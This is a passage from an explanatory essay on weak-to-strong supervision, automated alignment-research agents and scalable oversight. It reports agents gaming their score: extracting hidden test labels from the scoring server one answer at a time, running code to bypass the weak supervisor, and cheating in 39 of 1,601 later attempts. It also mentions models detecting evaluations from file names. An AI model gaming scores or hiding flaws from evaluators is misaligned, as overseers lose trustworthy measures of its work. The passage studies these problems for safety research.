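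Averaging out random errors cannot fully explain how the strong model outperformed its supervisor, because the weak model's errors depended on the input. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already represented the relevant concept before this training. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably represents whether code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which concept to use, which they can do even with many mistakes.

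#### Why people may be a different kind of supervisor

The same explanation suggests why the experiment may be too optimistic. A strong language model has read so much human writing that it may represent people's beliefs and misconceptions very well. It is less likely to already have a concept of a small model's mistakes. It could therefore imitate its supervisor more closely when trained on human labels than it did in the experiment. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which resembles the choice between reporting facts and predicting beliefs in ARC's example.

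They also point out that the strong model had already seen human-level work on similar tasks during its original training, so weak labels might bring out that ability easily. An ability beyond any human's might be harder to bring out, because it would not appear in human writing in the same way.

Both objections are convincing reasons not to treat a PGR as a forecast of how well people will supervise more capable models. The experiment can still be useful for comparing methods. But researchers can calculate a PGR only because they have the true labels, which a real overseer would lack.

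### AI agents that optimised the score

Because a program can calculate the PGR, researchers can also let AI agents search for ways to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this task to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to use a small open model to supervise a larger one in choosing the better of two chat answers. They could devise methods, train models, share findings and submit predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

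Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use.

This comparison favours the agents, which were free to invent new methods while the people tuned old ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would also have spent only 112 hours on the task. More importantly, the agents could submit unlimited predictions, so the test set was in effect a validation set and the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

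The agents also found ways to raise the score without improving the supervision. One was to extract the true labels from the server. An agent could change its answer to only one test question and see whether the PGR rose. With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between the weak model and the ceiling, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label.

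On coding problems, agents bypassed the weak supervisor by running the code to see whether it was right. On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the hacks.

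#### Where the methods transferred

The team tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's initial answers, which were much less accurate for code.

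A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's normal training systems was less successful. The improvement was only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. Anthropic calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and report a PGR of 0.78 for it, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, because they tried only a simple way of asking it to compare answers.

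The study is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a research problem with a clear score, though Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The study provides much less evidence about whether agents could choose a good score in the first place. The winning methods also failed to transfer to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear how useful they will be.

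### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later applied the approach to ten failures closer to what developers care about, including deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model.

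The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which strongly penalises uneven progress. Closing 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another gives an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%.

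For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they generally did better in audits by another AI system, which generated new conversations to provoke the failure. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports using several measurements with different weaknesses, although some of the scores came from a language model's judgement.

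The comparison with people was again uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose ideas but could not test and revise them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, and they note that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

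The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved retraining the same model to get a better score by luck, and none became a method the researchers reported. The rate covers only cheating their AI monitor could detect.

The methods may also have harmed the model in ways that the safety benchmarks did not measure. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test samples were too small for the check to reliably detect a drop of that size.

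In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on that audit, so the two versions may differ more in ordinary use than on the audit.

### Why good scores may not show that a model is aligned

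Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that a research programme could produce many good results of this kind and still reach a disastrously wrong conclusion about safety, even if the AI agents sabotage nothing. Developers want to know whether a new model will act as intended in situations where it could cause serious harm. They cannot safely put the model in those situations, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge what the proxies imply.

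Combining the evidence is also difficult, because the studies' errors may not be independent. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03%. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all five are wrong if it is. Then the chance that all five are wrong is about 10%, even if each study's overall chance of error is still 20%.

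AI agents could make this worse. Copies of one model have the same training and may repeat the same mistakes across hundreds of studies. Training on human approval also removes mainly the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are the hardest to catch. Some may be errors that human reviewers do not look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being evaluated.

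Chen and colleagues reply that their study used an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to determine whether a method worked. This is a fair defence of the results for the ten failures, but it does not answer the broader argument, because people still chose those failures and have to judge how much the benchmarks reveal about a model in use. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmarks are only proxies, and that agents have nothing to optimise until someone identifies a failure.

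Bowkis and colleagues are right that more scores do not remove the need for this judgement. Their claim that AI-written research will contain more hidden errors than human research is less certain. It rests mostly on plausible reasoning, and their examples of current mistakes are ones that somebody caught. Wen and colleagues report that they have so far been able to understand the agents' methods, and that checking them took far less time than devising their own. They expect this to change if training rewards only the outcome.

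### Combining human and AI judgement

When people cannot judge a task alone, the usual proposal is to give them AI assistance, an approach known as scalable oversight. It relies on checking work being easier than doing it. For example, a reviewer who could not find a bug in a long program may be able to confirm it once an AI critic points to the line.

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half of the serious errors in a set of reports. An AI critic correctly points to 70% of the errors, and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, which is 63% of all the errors. If the reviewer also finds half of the errors the critic missed, the pair finds 78%. If the critic misses only errors the reviewer would also miss, the pair finds 63%. Assistance therefore works best when people and AI have different weaknesses, as Liu and colleagues found for small photographs.

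The benefit also depends on whether the reviewer can check what the critic points out. A reviewer can verify that a program fails on an empty list, but if the critic objects that an experiment on a small model reveals little about a larger one, the reviewer has to make the same uncertain judgement as before. Dividing a hard question into smaller ones can help if the smaller ones are easier to judge. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can correctly combine answers whose errors are related.

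Chen and colleagues found that automated researchers did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. People may therefore contribute more by choosing the measurements, looking for ways to cheat them and deciding what a good score means than by supplying ideas. Anthropic similarly expects that evaluating experiments, rather than proposing them, could become the main bottleneck.

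### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

A different approach is to train a model on tasks with reliable labels and hope it does equally well on harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation. Results so far are mixed.

The experiments on tampering are a direct test because their trusted examples were deliberately easier than the untrusted ones. In the story experiments, the trusted stories were simple and came from a narrower range of prompts. Roger and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activity for these stories, and some did worse than chance on the harder ones. These classifiers gave higher scores to stories in which the AI only appeared to have met its target than to stories in which it had. They had learned a feature that worked on easy stories but was misleading on hard ones.

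The game with the honest and sneaky models had a better result. Its training used only a small model as the judge, yet the solutions also became easier for people to check. Leike had not expected this to work with such small models and easy problems. However, the experiment tested transfer from a model judge to human judges only on school mathematics, where every answer was known.

Models' good performance on tasks such as writing is weaker evidence of skill transfer from mathematics or code than it may seem. Developers cannot define good writing precisely, but people can often recognise it, so models have received useful feedback on it directly.

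Researchers also have to choose training tasks that depend on the right ability. For example, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, getting better at predicting their results will not help the model design tests that do.

To measure transfer, researchers need hard tasks whose answers they can hide. In sandwiching, people with less expertise supervise the model, and people with more expertise then supply better labels for scoring it. Leike notes that this stops working once no human expert can provide a better answer. Researchers could also use completed research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. The model could judge whether a study's conclusion was sound, and researchers could compare its judgment with the results of attempts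 to replicate the study. They would learn how well the model judges claims that people eventually tested, but would still have to extrapolate to claims that nobody can test.
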